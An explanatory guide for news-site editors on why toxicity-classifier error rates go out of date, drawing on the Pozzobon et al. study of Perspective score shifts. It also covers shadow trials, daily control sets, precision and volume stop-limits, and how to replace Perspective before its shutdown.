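A published error rate is useful only if the company states its denominator, the language and period it covers, the software version, and how the company found the errors. The period and version matter because an error rate can go out of date within months.

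### Why a test result expires

The news site's test describes one classifier, one set of rules and the comments of a few weeks. Four kinds of change can make it obsolete. In these examples, the site acts on comments above the higher threshold, where the classifier catches 200 of 500 harassing comments and wrongly flags 100 others:

| What changes | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Readers invent a coded insult, which adds 100 harassing comments a day that the classifier misses | Recall falls from 40% to 33%, while the number of flags and their precision stay the same |
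| Users | Several abusive readers leave, and harassment falls by half | Precision falls from 67% to 50%, though the classifier works as before |
| Rules | The editors let readers insult election candidates as well as serving politicians | Flags that used to be correct become wrongful removals |
| The model | The vendor retrains it | Any error rate can move in either direction |

The first of these is the hardest to notice, because moderators who read only flagged comments would see the same number of flags as before, with the same share of mistakes. In the second case, the software would become less trustworthy as the site became less abusive.

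### How Perspective's scores changed

A vendor can change a model without telling its customers. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much such changes had affected Perspective. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences that its creators had scored with Perspective before September 2020. Each sentence consists of a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give a language model the prompt and use Perspective to score what it writes next.

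In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts with Perspective. About 10,000 prompts that had scored above 0.5, the usual cut-off for "toxic", now scored below it, and 232 moved the other way. They report a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts, but the totals they list fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which is 46%.

The change was larger at the top of the scale. The collection's creators had chosen 25,000 full sentences that scored 0.75 or higher, but only 5,228 still scored that high in 2023. A site that acted on every score of 0.75 or higher would have flagged about four-fifths fewer of these sentences without changing its settings. Perspective's scores for threats and severe toxicity shifted even more than its main toxicity score, so the change would have had a greater effect on a site that used the threat score to enforce a rule against threats.

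Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public comparison that had been running for about six months. Its organisers had scored each model when they added it, so older entries had scores from an older version of Perspective. With current scores, the share of outputs that counted as toxic changed for 13 models. This changed 24 places in the ranking, because a model that moves up pushes others down. One OpenAI model went from 35th to 23rd, although its outputs had not changed.

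The study doesn't show whether the newer version was better, because nobody relabelled the texts by hand. Some of the drop may have been an improvement, since earlier versions gave high scores to harmless sentences about gay people. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had reason to retrain the model as slurs and coded language changed, but they object that it did so without a changelog or a way for users to stay on an older version. Jigsaw announced updates in an online group but said it could not announce all of them, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the largest shifts they saw.

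### A trial in which nothing disappears

A re-testing routine starts before launch. For two or three weeks, the software scores every new comment and records what it would have done, but doesn't remove or hold any. The site's existing moderation continues, and moderators don't see the new scores.

A trial can reveal problems that the labelled sample cannot. The number of flags may triple on the night of a big story, or the service may respond so slowly that comments appear before their scores. The service may also score only the beginning of each comment, as Perspective did. Editors can test for this limit by adding an insult to the end of a long comment.

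The trial also gives the editors a realistic estimate of their workload. If they planned to hold 300 comments a day and the software would have held 900 on a Sunday, they can change the threshold before any reader loses a comment.

### Tests after launch

After launch, the site needs to rerun a fixed test set whenever the model, the prompt or the rules change. The set can combine the 4,000 comments that moderators have already labelled with the site's functional tests. Because the texts and labels stay the same, any difference in the results comes from the software. If the rules have changed, moderators first have to relabel the affected comments.

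The vendor may not announce a change, so the site should also rescore a small control set every day. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend this kind of set to the organisers of public comparisons, who should rescore every older model whenever the control scores move. Five hundred comments are enough for a news site. If an update reverses only 1% of verdicts, the chance that at least one of the 500 changes is

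1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Comparing scores instead of verdicts is even more sensitive, because retraining a model usually moves nearly all of its scores a little.

A fixed set doesn't include insults that readers invent after it is compiled, so the editors also need a fresh random sample, perhaps every three months and after events such as an election. They draw and label it the same way as the first, including comments with low scores. A few hundred of the new comments can replace the oldest ones in the fixed set, as long as the editors rerun the current model on the updated set to get a baseline.

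### Limits that stop the software

The editors should decide before launch which results would make them switch an action off. After launch, everyone will be used to the lighter workload and tempted to dismiss a week of bad results.

The news site holds comments that score above 0.97, about 2,100 a week, and moderators read all of them. The site can therefore measure precision, the share of held comments that break the rule, every week without extra review. By the editors' own estimate of the harms, holding comments is justified if precision is at least 33%. The editors might set the limit at 50% to leave a margin. If precision fell below that, the software would stop holding comments and only sort them for the moderators.

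A site that deletes comments without human review has to check a sample of its deletions. Suppose its editors require at least 80% of deletions to be correct, and moderators check 200 random deletions each week. With 28 mistakes, the 95% Wilson interval for precision starts at 80.5%, and with 29 it starts just below 80%. The editors could stop automatic deletion in any week with 29 or more mistakes. If true precision is 90%, this rule will stop automatic deletion by chance in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If precision has fallen to 80%, the rule will do so within a week about 98% of the time.

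Some failures spread too quickly for a weekly check to catch in time. The Twitter bug that suspended people for writing "Memphis" would have affected many users within hours. A limit on volume can catch such failures sooner, and it needs no labeled comments. If the software flags four times as many comments in an hour as usual, it stops deleting and alerts an editor. It should still hold the highest-scoring comments, because a coordinated attack on someone would also cause a spike, and publishing everything would expose the target to the abuse.

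Each identifiable group also needs its own limit on the rate of wrong flags. If that rate rises from three to six times the average for comments written in a dialect, overall precision may barely change.

### Replacing Perspective by 31 December

If the news site's current classifier is Perspective and the editors start looking for a replacement in early December, they have less than four weeks to run both classifiers before Jigsaw closes Perspective.

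The editors cannot simply set the new model's threshold to 0.97, because its scores may use a different scale or measure something else. At that threshold, the new model might hold 30 comments a day or 3,000. Hartmann and colleagues add that the published guidance on Perspective's thresholds came from tests on particular texts and tasks, so it would not apply even to a similar model.

One way to get a provisional threshold is to choose the score above which the new model would also hold 300 comments a day. This keeps the workload the same, but the two models will not hold the same comments. Suppose that they agree on 180 of the 300:

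| Comments held by | Number a day | Harassing |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 180 | 130 |
| Perspective only | 120 | 70 |
| The new model only | 120 | 50 |

Moderators already read everything that Perspective holds, so they only need to label the 120 comments in the last row, which takes about 20 minutes a day. The new model's precision is 180 / 300, or 60%, which is lower than Perspective's 67% but within the editors' limit for holding comments. The comparison cannot reveal harassment that both models miss, so the site still needs a random sample to estimate recall. It also has to recheck each group's error rates, because the new model may make its mistakes on different people's comments.

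The editors should save Perspective's scores for the labelled test set and for several weeks of ordinary comments before the service closes, because nobody will be able to produce or verify new scores after 31 December. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so a site that misses the deadline can still compare a new model with the old one on public data. This comparison shows only how similar the two models are. If the editors treated Perspective's scores as correct answers, they would favour a replacement that repeated its mistakes, such as flagging people who quote abuse to denounce it.

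The editors also have to decide how much control they want over future changes to the classifier. If they run a downloadable model on their own server, nobody can retrain it without their knowledge, but it will not learn new insults until they update it. A hosted service may keep up with the language better, but the editors will depend on the daily control set to detect changes to the model. If the service offers dated versions, they can test an update before they switch.

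The editors should also find out what their own software does when Perspective stops responding. The software might publish every comment unchecked or hold all 100,000, depending on how its developers handled errors. The editors can test this in December by blocking the connection to Perspective for a few minutes on a copy of the site.

If the trial isn't finished by 1 January, the new model can still sort comments for moderators, who decide what to remove. The site can review readers' reports first and close the most heated threads overnight. For a few weeks, it may have to open fewer articles to comments, as *The New York Times* did when it relied on careful human moderation. This also limits what readers can say, but they can see which articles are closed, and the editors can reopen them as soon as the model passes its tests.
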